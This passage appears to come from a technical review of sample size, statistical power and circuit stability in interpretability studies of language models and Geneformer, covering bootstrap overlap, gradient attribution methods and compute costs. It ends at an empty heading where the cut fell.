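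The nine runs covered three model sizes, with three random seeds each. The F1 score measures agreement with the database by combining the share of listed links that are known with the share of known links that made the list. When the number of kidney cells rose from 200 to 1,000, the score fell in all nine runs. When the number rose to 3,000, the score fell again in seven of them.

The finding is weaker than it sounds. The database had only 51 known links among about 3.7 million possible pairs, and all the F1 scores were close to zero. AUROC, which uses the full ranking instead of the top 100, improved from 0.86 with 200 cells to 0.93 with 1,000. It measures the chance that a known link ranks above a randomly chosen other pair. The p-value of 0.002 for the drop in F1 is also valid only if the nine runs are independent. If only the three model sizes count as independent, a drop in all three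 has a p-value of 0.125.

Kendiukhov suggests that mixing cell states dilutes the links. If a link has strength $\rho_1$ in $n_1$ of $N$ cells and is absent from the rest, its pooled strength is roughly $(n_1/N)\rho_1$, so a strength of 0.6 in a fifth of the cells becomes 0.12. The larger kidney samples contained more cell types, which fits this idea. But in a controlled test with 500 cells, adding cell types improved the results. Kendiukhov concludes that the problem is specific to attention. The controlled test can't establish that, because it used correlations between genes instead of attention, and AUROC instead of F1. The attention scores hadn't become worse by AUROC either.

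The proposed remedy, *Cell-State Stratified Interpretability*, groups cells by how similarly the model represents them, scores each link within each group, and takes the highest or average score. The paper reports an improvement of up to 1.85 times on brain data, but its supplementary results give this figure for simulated cells. In that simulation, the method was given the true cell states and raised F1 from 0.49 to 0.90. With real attention scores from 497 brain cells, the largest gain in AUROC for any Geneformer layer was 0.06, and the layer that was already best did not improve.

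Stratifying is still sensible when there is good reason to expect effects to differ between groups, but it reduces power. If a researcher divides 200 cells into five groups of 40, the smallest detectable $d$ in each group rises from about 0.20 to about 0.45. Taking the highest of several noisy scores also favours scores that are high by chance. Kendiukhov checked for this by shuffling the group labels, which removed the benefit, as it should. In an ablation study, the researcher should define the groups before looking at the effects, because groups chosen for their different effects will appear to differ even if the difference is only noise.

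### More groups, more inputs or separate analyses

The choice depends first on whether the claim extends beyond the groups in the sample. In the example with four templates, the 95% interval for the head's equally weighted mean effect on those four templates runs from about −0.35 to −0.25. For templates in general, assuming the four are a random sample, it runs from −0.71 to 0.11. More prompts from the same templates would narrow the first interval but hardly change the second. Narrowing the second would require more templates.

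If adding a new group takes no more resources than adding another input from an existing one, the best design for a general claim uses one input per group. This is often nearly the case with public cell atlases, which already include cells from many donors. The donors still have to represent the intended population. In the same study of single-cell models, Kendiukhov could identify the donor from gene-pair scores with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.96 in lung data from four donors. Yet rebalancing the donors barely changed the average scores in the lung data, while it reversed the sign of 17% of the average scores in a less balanced immune dataset with 21 donors. These scores came from correlations, not ablations, but the lung result shows that a strong donor signal doesn't by itself make an average unreliable.

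New groups can be expensive, for example if someone has to write and check each template. If adding a group costs as much as $c$ extra inputs, the most precise design for a given budget has about

$$m = \sqrt{c\,\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

inputs per group. With $c$ = 100 and $\rho$ = 0.1, that is 30. With $\rho$ = 0.01 it is about 100, because inputs from the same group then overlap much less in the information they provide.

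Separate analyses make sense when the groups differ enough to change the conclusion, such as when a component helps in one template and has no effect in another. Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that the groups can be pooled. For example, with 67 cells from each of two tissues, a comparison has 80% power only if the mean effects differ by about half a standard deviation.

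## How much a whole circuit changes when the inputs are redrawn

A circuit combines thousands of estimates, one for each possible edge between components. Even if every estimate is fairly accurate, the same method can produce noticeably different circuits from different inputs.

### Edges near the cutoff

Suppose a researcher scores five edges and keeps the three with the largest mean effects. A second researcher does the same with new prompts. Each score has a standard error of 0.05.

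| Edge | True mean | First sample | Second sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| C | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| E | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.43 |

No estimate is off by more than 0.05, but the first researcher keeps A, B and C while the second keeps A, B and E. The circuits share two of the four edges found in either, so their Jaccard index is 0.5. Both researchers keep A and B because those edges lie far above the cutoff. C, D and E are so close together that noise determines which one is kept. If the errors in C and D are independent, D outranks C in 39% of samples. Using four times as many inputs reduces this only to 29%, and reducing it to 0.2% takes a hundred times as many.

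Real circuits can have many edges in this position. Suppose there are $g$ edges per unit of score around a fixed cutoff, each score has standard error $\sigma$, and $t$ is the distance of an edge's true score from the cutoff. The expected number of edges that one sample selects and an independent sample misses is

$$g\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \Phi\!\left(\frac{t}{\sigma}\right)\Phi\!\left(-\frac{t}{\sigma}\right)dt = \frac{g\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 0.56\,g\sigma.$$

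If there are 50 edges in every 0.01 of score and the standard error $\sigma$ is 0.01, two circuits of 200 edges found from different samples would each contain about 28 edges that the other lacks. Their Jaccard index would be 172/228, or 0.75. Because $\sigma$ is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of inputs, four times as many inputs would raise the index to 0.87, and 16 times as many would raise it to 0.93.

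The Geneformer studies also used a fixed cutoff. For the hypothetical mix of effects used earlier (100 with a true $d$ of 0.6, 200 with 0.4 and 500 with 0.3), two independent samples of 20 cells each would give edge lists with a Jaccard index of about 0.23, and samples of 200 cells each would give about 0.61. These figures ignore the consistency rule.

To see where unstable edges rank in real circuits, Makou and colleagues ranked all edges with a separate scoring method and divided each rank by the circuit's size, so a ratio of 1 marks the cutoff for selection. Edges that appeared under only one of their five conditions had a median ratio of 1.1 to 3.3, depending on the model, so most of them ranked beyond the cutoff. The median for edges that appeared under all five was 0.39 to 0.50, well inside it.

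### A hundred bootstrap datasets

Méloux and colleagues measured the instability by making 100 *bootstrap* datasets for each task and finding a circuit from each with EAP-IG, which uses gradients to estimate the patching effect of every edge at once. A bootstrap dataset consists of $n$ inputs drawn with replacement from the $n$ in the original dataset, so some inputs appear several times and others not at all. The researchers also tried newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts. The table gives the mean Jaccard index between pairs of circuits.

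| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing years, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Comparing years, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Indirect object, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Indirect object, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Subject–verb agreement, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
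| Subject–verb agreement, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Subject–verb agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Published mean | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

The published means don't all cover the same cases, because the study did not paraphrase the subject–verb prompts. On the five rows that have all three figures, the means are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that a circuit should reach a mean Jaccard index of 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. Only one of the eight rows reaches that level under the bootstrap. If sampling noise caused all the instability, and edges were spread evenly around the cutoff, raising the index from 0.56 to 0.8 would take about six times as many inputs.

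A single threshold for all circuits is hard to justify, though. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's circuit for indirect objects had only seven edges under the default settings, so replacing one edge lowers the index to 6/8, or 0.75, which is too low to pass. A high index can also be close to chance. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) found an overlap of 0.78–0.80 between repeated extractions from the same model, but for the sparser circuits, random selections of the same size overlapped by 0.75–0.77. Two random selections of 10 edges from a pool of 12 would overlap by about that much. By contrast, two random 200-edge circuits in GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 possible edges, would have an index of about 0.003.

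A circuit can be stable across datasets and still often give different answers from the full model. For subject–verb agreement in Llama-3.2-1B, the stability of circuits from new datasets only just reached 0.80, and their answers differed from the full model's on 77% of inputs.

### Why bootstrap circuits can agree less than fresh ones

It seems odd that redrawing the same inputs changes a circuit more than using new ones. A bootstrap dataset contains only about 63% of the original inputs, and its average estimates the population mean about as precisely as an average over half as many separate inputs. But two bootstrap datasets come from the same original inputs, so they share part of their error. For averages, the two effects cancel. If $\bar{x}^*_1$ and $\bar{x}^*_2$ are the averages from two bootstrap datasets,

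$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{x}^*_1 - \bar{x}^*_2) \approx \frac{2s^2}{n},$$

which is the same as for two fresh samples of $n$ inputs. The selection rule can still respond differently in the two cases, but missing inputs alone do not explain a gap as large as 0.56 against 0.79.

Balanced datasets could explain some of it. In the earlier example with four templates, the effects had a variance of 0.16, of which 0.05 came from differences between templates. If every new dataset contains exactly 50 prompts per template, those differences no longer add to the variation between datasets, and the variance of the mean falls by about 31%. An ordinary bootstrap keeps the full variance because the mix of templates changes with each resample.

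For the indirect-object task in the Llama models, the more likely reason is that the original dataset was unlike the new ones. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's bootstrap circuits disagreed with the full model on 69% of inputs, but so did the circuit from the original dataset without resampling, so resampling didn't cause the disagreement. Circuits from new datasets disagreed on 22%. Without the two Llama rows for this task, the average gap in overlap falls from 0.23 to 0.16.

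The bootstrap estimates how much a circuit depends on the particular inputs in one dataset. Fresh datasets show more directly what another researcher would find with new inputs from the same source, and paraphrases test whether the circuit stays the same when the wording changes. Fresh data is the better choice if a program can generate more prompts. The bootstrap is more useful for inputs that are hard to collect, such as donated tissue, but it can't show what would happen with kinds of input missing from the original dataset.

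### A steadier gradient score

Wu and colleagues tried to make circuits more stable without adding inputs. EAP-IG moves an input from its corrupted version to the clean one in small steps, then multiplies the total change in an edge's activity by the average gradient, where the gradient is the output's sensitivity to that activity. Their revised method, CEAP, multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in activity during that step and adds the results.

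CEAP and EAP-IG score an edge differently when its activity changes unevenly. Suppose an edge's activity rises by 1 during the first of two steps, when the gradient is 2, and stays constant during the second, when the gradient is 0. CEAP gives the edge a score of 2 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 2, while EAP-IG gives it 1 × (2 + 0)/2 = 1. EAP-IG would therefore rank it below an edge that contributes a steady 1.5, even though patching the first edge changes the output more. Wu and colleagues proved that when the output is a sum of separate branches, CEAP always ranks edges correctly by how much patching them changes the output, and EAP-IG does not always do so.

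One test of stability compared two circuit-finding methods, CEAP and EAP-IG, on four subsamples of 1,000 prompts, drawn from about 10,000 per task. It measured the overlap between the resulting circuits in all six possible pairs. The test covered three tasks and four models, the largest being Pythia-2.8B, with each template analysed separately. CEAP's circuits overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's or more. They also reproduced the model's behaviour about as well, which matters because a method that always returned the same arbitrary edges would have perfect overlap. The six comparisons reuse only four circuits, so they give little information about how much the average overlap would change with another set of subsamples.

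### Different edges, similar performance

Makou and colleagues question whether unstable edges matter for what a circuit does. They used ACDC to find 75 circuits, removing edges one at a time when doing so hardly changed the model's output. In the largest of the five Pythia models, Pythia-1.4b, 21–27% of edges appeared in all three draws from the same condition, and the mean Jaccard index was 0.39. Yet in all five models, the circuits were on average about as accurate on prompts from another draw as on prompts from their own, with ratios between 0.990 and 1.017.

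In the four models with more than 70 million parameters, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. Requiring an edge to appear in all five conditions was too strict, since those edges recovered only 14% in Pythia-1.4b. In a follow-up on subject–verb agreement, the edges found in a majority of conditions also recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy or slightly more, at 99.6–103.8% on average.

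Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78–93% of examples, but this doesn't show that they fail on the same ones. Circuits with accuracies of 88–96%, roughly what these had, would agree on 79–92% of examples even if they made their mistakes independently.

Makou and colleagues also ran a positive control to check that their tests could detect a real difference in mechanism. They trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy a token from earlier in the prompt, and after the other, it had to ignore the prompt and give an answer memorized in training. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating the attention heads after the first layer impaired only copying, while ablating the MLP blocks in the same layers impaired only the memorized answers, so the two rules used different components.

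In those six models, circuits for the same rule had a Jaccard index of 0.79 across draws, while circuits for different rules had an index of 0.21. The clearest difference was in performance, as edges found for only one rule gave no benefit on the other, whereas edges found for only one kind of token in the main experiment helped almost as much on other kinds. The control shows that the method can separate mechanisms this distinct, but mechanisms in a pretrained model could overlap more and be harder to separate.

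Stable performance can be enough for some practical uses. *CircuitSteer* (2026) finds circuits of features in Gemma-2-2B and averages the features' directions into vectors that researchers add to the model's activity to change its behaviour. When the study redrew the examples, the edges had a Jaccard index of 0.77 for one behaviour and 0.58 for sycophancy, but the vectors had cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97 respectively (1 means the same direction). The test used only two draws, but it shows that an average over a circuit can be much more reproducible than its list of edges.

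### When the analysis settings change too

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, disputes that different circuits are interchangeable. The study searched GPT-2 small for indirect object identification circuits, using 15,840 combinations of prompts and settings from published software, and 7,561 of these produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of its edges. Agreement on which examples the circuits got right was also close to chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

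The 4% mostly reflects differences in circuit size. The circuits had from 10 to 10,000 edges, and the Jaccard index of two circuits can't exceed the size of the smaller divided by the size of the larger. In 47% of all pairs, one circuit was at least 25 times as large as the other, so the index could not have exceeded 0.04 even if the larger circuit contained every edge of the smaller one.

*Containment* avoids this problem by measuring the share of the smaller circuit's edges that also appear in the larger one. In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), circuits for indirect objects from different random seeds had a median Jaccard index of 0.53 but a containment of 0.93. These values are consistent with a smaller circuit that has about 60% as many edges as the larger one and lies almost entirely inside it.

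The low kappa also has more than one possible explanation. Mahale's least accurate groups of circuits were right 51% of the time on a two-way choice, so they were practically guessing and had no common behaviour. The most accurate groups were right 95% of the time, and a low kappa there means that the circuits' few mistakes fell on different examples. The circuits could have used different mechanisms, or they could have been incomplete copies of the same one with different edges missing.

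Mahale's results on settings are more convincing. The study described each circuit by its size and by whether it lay mostly in early, middle or late layers. The descriptions of two circuits differed 73.2% of the time. Using the same sample of prompts lowered this only to 73.1%, while using the same evaluation metric lowered it to 59.4%. Circuits of the same size still differed in location 27% of the time. Most edge swaps would not change such coarse descriptions, so the tiny effect of the prompts is compatible with the bootstrap results. But redrawing or adding prompts would do little to settle the disagreement about where the behaviour happens.

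### Tests of a given circuit

Another kind of test checks whether a given circuit performs as claimed. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turned the usual claims about circuits into formal hypotheses and tested published circuits against them. A circuit for completing docstrings (descriptions inside computer code) passed the minimality test, which checks for unnecessary edges. For two of the circuits, removing 20% of the edges hardly affected how well they approximated the model.

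Makou and colleagues used a simpler test, comparing each of their circuits with 100 random sets of the same number of edges. Every circuit did better than all 100, so each has a p-value of 1/101, or about 0.01. The test is easy to pass because randomly chosen edges rarely form a working path from input to output.

Neither test shows whether the circuit is unique, since two circuits with few edges in common can both pass. Choosing the one with the better score is also unreliable. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of circuits of the same size, found by the same method, across 14 tasks. A standard measure of how closely a circuit reproduces the model's output gave the worse circuit the better score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

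### Which differences more inputs would remove

If circuits differ because the samples are too small, larger samples will make them more alike. The edges have different true effects, and a larger sample gives a more accurate ranking of them. A researcher can check this by drawing several fresh samples at each of, say, 200, 800 and 3,200 inputs and comparing the circuits found at each size. If the overlap levels off well below 1, something other than sample size is responsible.

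More inputs won't identify a single correct circuit if several work equally well, a problem known as *non-identifiability*. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) listed every candidate explanation in small networks trained on logical functions, and found many circuits that made no errors. Extra data can hide the problem, because when there is almost no noise, a method may make the same arbitrary choice every time. The Jaccard index would then be close to 1 even though other circuits work just as well.

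Ablating the whole circuit can reveal some of these alternatives, because a network with a complete second route outside the circuit should still be able to do the task. When Makou and colleagues removed each of their 75 circuits, accuracy fell to zero in 69 cases and to at most 0.44% in the other six. A complete backup outside any of these circuits is therefore unlikely, but alternatives that share some essential edges with them could still exist.

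Circuits can also differ because they describe the same mechanism in different ways. A lenient threshold includes minor edges that a strict one leaves out, and the list of edges can change while the attention heads they connect stay the same. Using the same settings removes these differences, as does comparing circuits at a coarser level, such as whole heads, but adding more inputs does not. Makou and colleagues' results are consistent with a mixture of noisy selection and interchangeable edges, and they don't claim to know how much each contributes.

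### Methods that aim for consistency

Some newer tools redraw the inputs as part of the search. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, finds each circuit again on three resamples of the data and reports the mean Jaccard index. Three circuits are enough to show severe instability but give only a rough estimate of the index.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) reruns a discovery method on many random subsamples and counts how often it selects each component. It then certifies the component as inside or outside the circuit, or abstains if the result is too close. Certification guarantees that a limited number of changes to the dataset would not reverse the decision. The certificate would still hold if the network contained an equally good circuit elsewhere. *CIRCUS* (2026) counts how often each edge is selected across analysis settings instead of subsamples, and sorts edges into core, contingent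 and noise. These counts depend on which settings the researcher includes.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, look for the part of a computation that stays the same when the wording changes. Their method, Spectral Circuit Analysis, uses several paraphrases of each prompt and calculates the gradient of the task error with respect to each of the network's weights. It averages these gradients over the paraphrases, which reduces the noise from wording in proportion to the square root of their number. It then finds the main directions the averages share within each layer, and ranks attention heads and parts of MLP blocks by how much they contribute to those directions.

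Across 12 tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, the rankings did as well as or better than those from gradient-based patching, roughly speaking, and didn't require corrupted prompts. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the top ten heads all belonged to the circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand. The averaging assumes that paraphrases share a mechanism, but Wu and colleagues' results on templates call that into question.

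## What a tracing run costs and what extra inputs displace

Larger samples make estimates and circuits steadier, but the model has to process every added input once for each component under test. A researcher who doubles the number of inputs must therefore double the computation or test about half as many components.

### Counting forward passes

Suppose a study ablates $k$ components, one at a time, on $n$ inputs. Each input needs one clean run, which serves as the comparison for every component, and one ablated run per component. The number of forward passes is therefore

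$$n(1 + k).$$

Activation patching adds another run per input to record the replacement activity, bringing the total to $n(2 + k)$ runs. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, says the computation grows with $nk$ and is prohibitive when there are many components. Sun counts more than 1.5 million edges in the language model Llama-3.1-8B, so patching each one on 100 prompts would take over 150 million runs.

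For the selective Geneformer study, the formula gives 200 × 31 = 6,200 passes per source layer, or 24,800 for all four layers. Kendiukhov reports 24,776, which took 7.5 hours on Apple hardware, or about 1.1 seconds per pass. If time grows in proportion to the number of cells, the same study would take about 19 hours with 500 cells and 38 hours with 1,000.

The exhaustive study used one of Geneformer's 18 layers as its source. With 20 cells, it required 4,065 × 20 = 81,300 ablated passes, which took 17.7 hours on one laptop. With 200 cells, it would have taken 177 hours, or about a week. Repeating the study for all 17 layers that have later layers to measure would take about 12 days with 20 cells and four months with 200.

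### Why some passes take longer

The number of passes is only a rough guide to running time. In the selective study, ablating features in layer 0 took 150 minutes, while ablating the same number in layer 15 took 71. The program measured 17 later layers in the first case and two in the second, and an autoencoder must translate the activity at every gene position in each measured layer.

In a second experiment, Kendiukhov repeated the tracing from layers 0, 5 and 11 on K562 cells with the multi-tissue autoencoders, which existed for only four layers. The number of passes was almost the same, but the average number of later layers measured fell from 11.7 to 2, and the time fell from 376 minutes to about 210. The difference implies that each pass takes roughly 0.06 seconds per measured layer, plus 0.57 seconds for everything else. These figures also reproduce the times for all four source layers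 in the main experiment to within about 10%.

The choice of model affects running time even more. The smaller scGPT took 37 minutes for 18,495 passes, while Geneformer took 3.2 hours for nearly the same number on the same kinds of cells.

### Reusing the clean runs

Before ablating anything, *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* ran the unmodified model on all 20 cells and stored the activity at layer 5, that activity translated into features, and the feature values at the three later layers. Each ablated run could then start from the stored layer 5 activity and pass through only the remaining 12 layers.

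According to the study, this cache cut the computation from about 20 days to 17.7 hours, a factor of 27. The steps the study describes explain only a threefold reduction. Without the cache, each combination of a feature and a cell would need two full runs, or 36 layers of computation instead of 12, and the whole computation would take a little over two days.

The study gives no breakdown of the 20 days. The estimate may have assumed 200 cells, as in the selective study. Two or three times the projected week would be 15 to 22 days. If the estimate did assume 200 cells, most of the saving came from using fewer cells.

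A cache also takes up memory, which can limit the number of inputs. If the program stores all 4,608 feature values at each gene position, an average K562 cell needs about 160 megabytes for the source layer and three later ones. Twenty cells need about 3 gigabytes, and 200 cells need about 32. With all 12 later layers, 200 cells would need about 100 gigabytes, slightly more than the laptop's 96. Storing only the 32 active features at each position would reduce the memory needed for feature values by a factor of nearly 100.

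### What the same passes could buy

The selective study could have divided its 6,200 passes per layer differently. The last column gives the result of the earlier power calculation for each number of cells.

| Cells | Features ablated per layer | Detectable $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 309 | 0.66 |
| 50 | 123 | 0.40 |
| 200 | 30 | 0.20 |
| 500 | 11 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.09 |

Halving the detectable effect therefore leaves enough passes for only about a quarter as many features. Five features per layer would give very little information about a layer with more than 4,000 in use. Adding source layers likewise leaves fewer passes for cells, because each adds another $nk$ ablated passes.

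Measuring extra later layers adds relatively little computing time because it requires no new passes. At 0.06 seconds per layer, measuring all 12 layers after layer 5 would have lengthened the exhaustive study from 17.7 hours to about 29. In the same time, the study could have kept to three later layers and used 33 cells instead of 20, which would have lowered the detectable $d$ only from 0.66 to about 0.50.

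Ablating combinations of components takes much more computing time than ablating them one at a time. The exhaustive paper also describes an experiment that ablated eight sets of three features on 200 cells. For each cell, a set needs seven ablations (three single features, three pairs and all three together) plus a clean run, for a total of 12,800 passes, which took 6.5 hours. Removing three related features together had only about 59% of the sum of their separate effects. The same number of passes could have tested 63 features one at a time. Ablating every pair of the 4,065 features in layer 5, even with just 20 cells, would take about four years at the exhaustive study's speed.

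Testing combinations of components can still be a better use of passes than adding inputs, because some components take over when others fail. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, examined the heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name in indirect object identification, and their backups. Scored alone, the backups appeared more important (0.74) than the primary heads (0.14). When the scores accounted for how the heads compensate for each other, the order reversed, with 0.60 for the backups and 1.16 for the primary heads. Running more prompts would have made the first pair of scores more precise but no less misleading.

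Testing every combination of components is infeasible because the number of combinations doubles with each added component, and GPT-2 small has 144 heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues instead train a program to choose promising sets of heads. The compute required depends on the number of training steps, sets per step and prompts per step, not on the number of heads in the model. The researcher fixes all three in advance.

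### When the inputs have to fit in memory

Graphics processors handle many inputs at once, in a batch, so an extra input adds little time until the batch fills the memory. Larger models leave less memory for inputs. In Makou and colleagues' study of Pythia models, this limit reduced the number of inputs used to trace each circuit.

The study set ACDC to use 256 examples per circuit, but the software used only the first batch, so the number of examples used equalled the batch size.

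| Model | Examples used to find each copying circuit |
|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 256 |
| Pythia-160m | 256 |
| Pythia-410m | 128 |
| Pythia-1b | 96 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 64 |

Makou and colleagues point out that comparisons within each model remain balanced, because every condition and draw used the same number of examples. Comparisons between models are harder to interpret because the sample sizes differ. All else equal, an average over 64 examples has twice the standard error of an average over 256. The low overlap between Pythia-1.4b's circuits, a mean Jaccard index of 0.39 across draws, could partly reflect its smaller sample. If sampling noise caused all the disagreement and edges were spread evenly around the cutoff, 256 examples would raise the index to about 0.64. This estimate is rough because ACDC decides on edges one after another.

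Memory limits the size of a batch, but a sample can span several batches. For each edge, a program could run four batches of 64, average the results and then decide whether to remove the edge. The search would take about four times as long as with one batch but use no more memory at any one time.

Makou and colleagues say that computing time already limited how many draws and thresholds they could try. The whole project took about 736 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), with 289 used to choose thresholds and 447 to find circuits. They report that single runs took from 80 seconds to 3.5 hours, so the 75 copying circuits can account for at most about 260 of the 447 hours. The rest presumably includes other runs, such as the follow-up on subject–verb agreement.

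Repeating such a search uses compute that could go to more inputs. Searching three draws of 64 examples takes roughly as much compute as one search with 192. The single search gives a steadier circuit, but comparing the circuits from the three draws shows how much the circuit varies, which a single search can't measure.

### Storing the effect on each input

For ablation studies that average effects over inputs, repeats can be almost free if the program saves the right data. Both Geneformer studies used Welford's algorithm, which updates a mean and a variance as each cell arrives and then discards that cell's result. If $x_n$ is the effect on the $n$th cell, the updates are

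$$\bar{x}_n = \bar{x}_{n-1} + \frac{x_n - \bar{x}_{n-1}}{n}, \qquad M_n = M_{n-1} + (x_n - \bar{x}_{n-1})(x_n - \bar{x}_n),$$

and the variance is $M_n/(n-1)$. The first three effects of the invented attention head were −0.9, −0.4 and 0.1. After two prompts the mean is −0.65 and $M$ is 0.125. The third effect changes them to −0.4 and 0.5, so the variance is 0.25, exactly as if the program had kept all three numbers.

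Keeping only running totals saves some storage. For the selective study's 5.1 million pairs of features, the totals take up roughly 100 megabytes, while the separate effects on all 200 cells would take about 4 gigabytes. Four gigabytes is little for a modern computer, and discarding the separate effects rules out most later checks. A mean and a variance aren't enough to run a bootstrap, compare tissues, or tell whether a few unusual cells produced an edge.

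If each cell's effects are saved separately, a bootstrap needs no further model runs, and a thousand bootstrap samples would take minutes to compute. Rerunning the model for each sample would take 7,500 hours, or about ten months. The researcher could also use the saved effects to split the cells in half and compare the edges found in each half, or to see which edges would have been listed with 50 or 100 cells.

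This works when a study scores components separately and averages the scores. It doesn't work for ACDC. Whether ACDC removes an edge depends on which edges it has already removed, so each bootstrap sample would need a new search.

Researchers should store effects for the unit they treat as an observation. One effect per cell is enough to resample cells. Storing effects at each of the roughly 2,000 gene positions in a cell would take about 8 terabytes for the selective study, and the positions are not independent. Per-cell effects would take only about 2.3 terabytes even for a map of all 17 source layers that measures every later layer on 200 cells. The forward passes for that map would take nearly six months on the same hardware, so storage is a minor part of the resources it needs.

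Separate running totals for blocks of cells would take even less space, and they may be recoverable from the selective study's files. Its program saved partial results every 50 cells so that it could resume after an interruption. If those files still exist, subtracting each set of totals from the next would give the results for four separate blocks of 50 cells. Kendiukhov could then check which edges recur across blocks, without running the model again.

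### Is more data cheap?

The researcher who ran the 2025 demonstration with tokens from 50 responses advises anyone with a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05 to collect more data and aim for 0.001, since data are usually easy to get in interpretability. When a real effect is tested with 80% power, almost three-quarters of the significant results have p-values below 0.01, so a string of values just under 0.05 is a reason to doubt the effect.

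This is good advice for the invented attention head. Its ten prompts gave a p-value of about 0.04. If the estimated effect is right, about 25 prompts should bring it to 0.001, and the extra 15 prompts take only 30 forward passes. But the researcher shouldn't check after every new prompt and stop at the first significant result. With up to 100 checks at the 5% level, an effect of zero would appear significant more than a third of the time. It is safer to choose the larger sample size in advance or to test the new prompts separately.

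Prompts and cells may be easy to obtain even when the experiment needs a lot of computation. The gene-perturbation dataset that supplied the K562 cells contains more than 640,000 cells, so the Geneformer studies could easily have found more. The added computation depends on how many interventions each new input requires.

| Experiment | Passes per extra input | Time per extra input |
|---|---|---|
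| Zeroing one attention head | 2 | – |
| Zeroing each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads | 145 | – |
| Selective Geneformer study, four layers | 124 | about 2 minutes |
| Exhaustive Geneformer study, one layer | 4,065, plus a clean run | about 53 minutes |

Edge-by-edge searches can take even more computing time. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports that ACDC took about five hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, to find the circuit for a single prompt in GPT-2 Large, because each edge required two forward passes. Gradient-based methods took under ten seconds per prompt. At ACDC's rate, finding separate circuits for 200 prompts would take about six weeks on one A100. Finding one shared circuit for all 200 would take less time, because ACDC can process the prompts in batches.

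Even 1,000 cells would add only about 30 hours to the selective study on the same hardware, despite Kendiukhov's concern about the computing time a larger sample would need. The ablated runs don't depend on each other, so several computers could share them. The advice to collect more data is reasonable for that study, provided the analysis no longer discards every effect below 0.5. It is much harder to follow for a map of the whole model, where going from 20 cells to 200 would lengthen the job from about two weeks to several months.

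## Errors that more inputs do not remove

When a network has too many components to ablate one at a time, researchers often estimate the effects from gradients. Each extra input then takes very little computation, but the estimates can contain an error that averaging over more inputs does not reduce. Exact ablations avoid that error, but they can still miss components whose role depends on what other components are doing.

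### Scoring every component at once

*Attribution patching* uses the gradient, the output's sensitivity to a component's activity. A backward pass, which works through the network from output to input, computes it for every component at once. The method then assumes that the output keeps changing at the same rate all the way to the replacement value. In the notation used earlier for the per-input effect $S$, the estimate is

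$$\hat{S}(e, x, x') = \bigl(M_e(x') - M_e(x)\bigr)^{\top}\,\nabla_m Y(x, m)\Big|_{m = M_e(x)}.$$

Suppose the invented attention head outputs a single number, 2.0 on the Colosseum prompt, where the gradient is 0.3. Setting the output to zero changes it by −2.0, so the estimated effect is −0.6. The real ablation gave −0.9.

Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of inputs, however many edges it scores (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*). Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, used it to score all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small on 100 examples in 1.6 seconds. Exact patching would have taken more than 3 million forward passes.

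Attribution patching saves computation only when there are few output measures, because each measure needs its own backward pass. The exhaustive Geneformer study measured 13,824 later features. Attribution patching would have needed a backward pass for each of them in every cell, compared with the study's 4,065 ablated forward passes, so it would have saved nothing.

*Integrated gradients*, the technique behind EAP-IG, average the gradient over $Z$ points along the way:

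$$\hat{S}_{\text{IG}} = \bigl(M_e(x') - M_e(x)\bigr)^{\top}\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{z=1}^{Z} \nabla_m Y(x, m_z).$$

If only one component moves along this path, the estimate approaches the exact effect as the number of steps $Z$ grows. But each component then needs $Z$ forward and backward passes, while exact patching needs one forward pass. For the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, ten steps require 10,240 backward passes per prompt. Zhang and Wang estimate that this takes about 25 GPU-days per task.

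The affordable versions move many components together. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark of interpretability methods, use five steps. Moving the whole input takes five passes, and moving the activity one layer at a time takes five per layer, or 60 for GPT-2 small. Because the components move together, their scores include interactions, so extra steps don't bring them to the effect of patching one component alone. (CEAP, the steadier score from Wu and colleagues, also moves the whole input.)

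### Bias and variance

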